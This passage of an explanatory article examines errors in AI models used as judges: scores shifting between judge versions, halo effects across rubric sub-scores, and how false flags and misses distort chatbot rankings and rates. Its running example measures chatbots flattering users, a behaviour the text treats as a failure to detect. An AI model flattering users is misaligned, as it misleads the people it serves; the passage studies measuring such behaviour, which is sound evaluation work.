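| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

If a school switched its judge from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 between two years, its pupils' average score would fall by 133 points even if they wrote equally well in both. Other updates shift scores in different directions, so the effect of one update doesn't help predict the effect of the next. The judges' agreement with human scores also changed in four of the five pairs, although Sunkavalli had expected only their severity to change.

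A simple precaution is to have both versions of the judge score the same fixed set of texts. Twenty essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, but detecting the 19-point shift took about 100. The old version has to score the texts while it is still available, and Sunkavalli lost access to Sonnet 4 midway through the study.

### Halo

Many rubrics add up several sub-scores, such as correctness, completeness and style. In a halo effect, one general impression influences all the sub-scores. For example, a judge might rate a reply too high for correctness because its tone is confident. The errors in the sub-scores then cancel out less. Averaging five sub-scores cuts the error variance to a fifth if the errors are independent, but only to three fifths if they correlate at 0.5.

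Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, studied judges' scores on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark in which a judge compares chatbots' answers to 500 difficult user questions. Four older judges (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5-Turbo, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-32B) rated correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then gave an overall verdict. The rank correlations between most of the five criteria were above 0.93, so in practice the rubric measured little more than one quality.

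A halo effect could explain these correlations, but a better chatbot may also really be more correct, more complete and better written. Still, correlations this high are suspicious, because a more complete answer is often less concise. Statistical models that predicted the overall verdicts from the sub-scores on the five criteria also left 26% of the variance unexplained for GPT-4o-mini and up to 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B.

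A model's scores for one aspect of writing can match human scores for that aspect even when the model is tracking only general proficiency. In *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (Bannò, Knill and Gales, 2026), models scored texts by language learners, and their overall scores sometimes predicted the human scores for a particular aspect better than their scores for that aspect did.

Model judges may show no more halo than people do. Sunkavalli's planned comparison suggested that they showed more than trained raters, but it compared judges' scores for the Brazilian essays with human scores for the English ones. When judges and people scored the same English essays on the same traits, no judge showed more halo than the more affected of the two human raters. Sunkavalli considers the question open.

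Asking for each sub-score in a separate call reduces the effect. In the audit, this roughly halved the correlation between sub-scores after controlling for essay quality, from a median of 0.31 to 0.16 across six cheap judges. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate calls for this reason, citing the psychologist Edward Thorndike's 1920 work on halo in human ratings. When Feuer and colleagues scored the criteria one at a time, the scores changed a lot but the ranking of the chatbots did not. A judge that looks for nine behaviours in one call may show the same effect, since one shameless compliment could make it more likely to flag harmless remarks nearby.

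### Rankings and absolute claims

If a judge's error rates are the same for every chatbot, the errors usually don't change the chatbots' ranking. Suppose chatbot X flatters in 1% of its utterances and chatbot Y in 2%. The judge from the first example would report rates of 2.78% and 3.56%. Y still ranks as worse, but it appears to flatter only 1.3 times as often as X, when it actually flatters twice as often. Similarly, a judge that is equally lenient to both chatbots raises their average band scores by the same amount, so the gap between them stays the same, except near the ends of the scale.

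The order is at risk when the error depends on the chatbot. If X has a habit of polite openings that raises its false-flag rate from 2% to 3%, its reported rate becomes 3.77% and it drops below Y. For rare failures, the difference between two reported rates is approximately

$$q_X - q_Y \approx s\,(r_X - r_Y) + (f_X - f_Y)$$

so with $s$ at 80%, one extra point of false flags outweighs a true difference of up to 1.25 points. The same can happen with band scores. If two chatbots deserve averages of 2.0 and 2.3, and the judge is 0.4 levels more lenient towards the first because it likes the style, they swap places.

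An absolute claim is wrong even if the error is the same for everyone. "The chatbot flatters users in 2.78% of its utterances" would be nearly three times too high. Turning a band score into a share, as Bloom does with its cutoff of 7, creates the same problem, because every conversation above the cutoff is in effect a flag, with its own $s$ and $f$. The effect can be large. With a hypothetical pass mark of 600 points in Sunkavalli's audit, essays that the human reference passed but Amazon's Nova Lite failed made up 56% of the collection. Subtracting Nova Lite's average severity cut these wrong failures to 10%, but it then passed another 16% of the essays that should have failed.

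For a rare failure, a developer can avoid most of the problem by having people check the flags. In the first example, they would read 278 flagged utterances instead of labelling tens of thousands of clean ones. If they make no mistakes, they confirm 80 flags, a rate of 0.8%. This is below the true rate of 1% because the judge missed a fifth of the flattery, but false flags no longer inflate the rate. After the developer halves the flattery, the confirmed rate also halves, to 0.4%.
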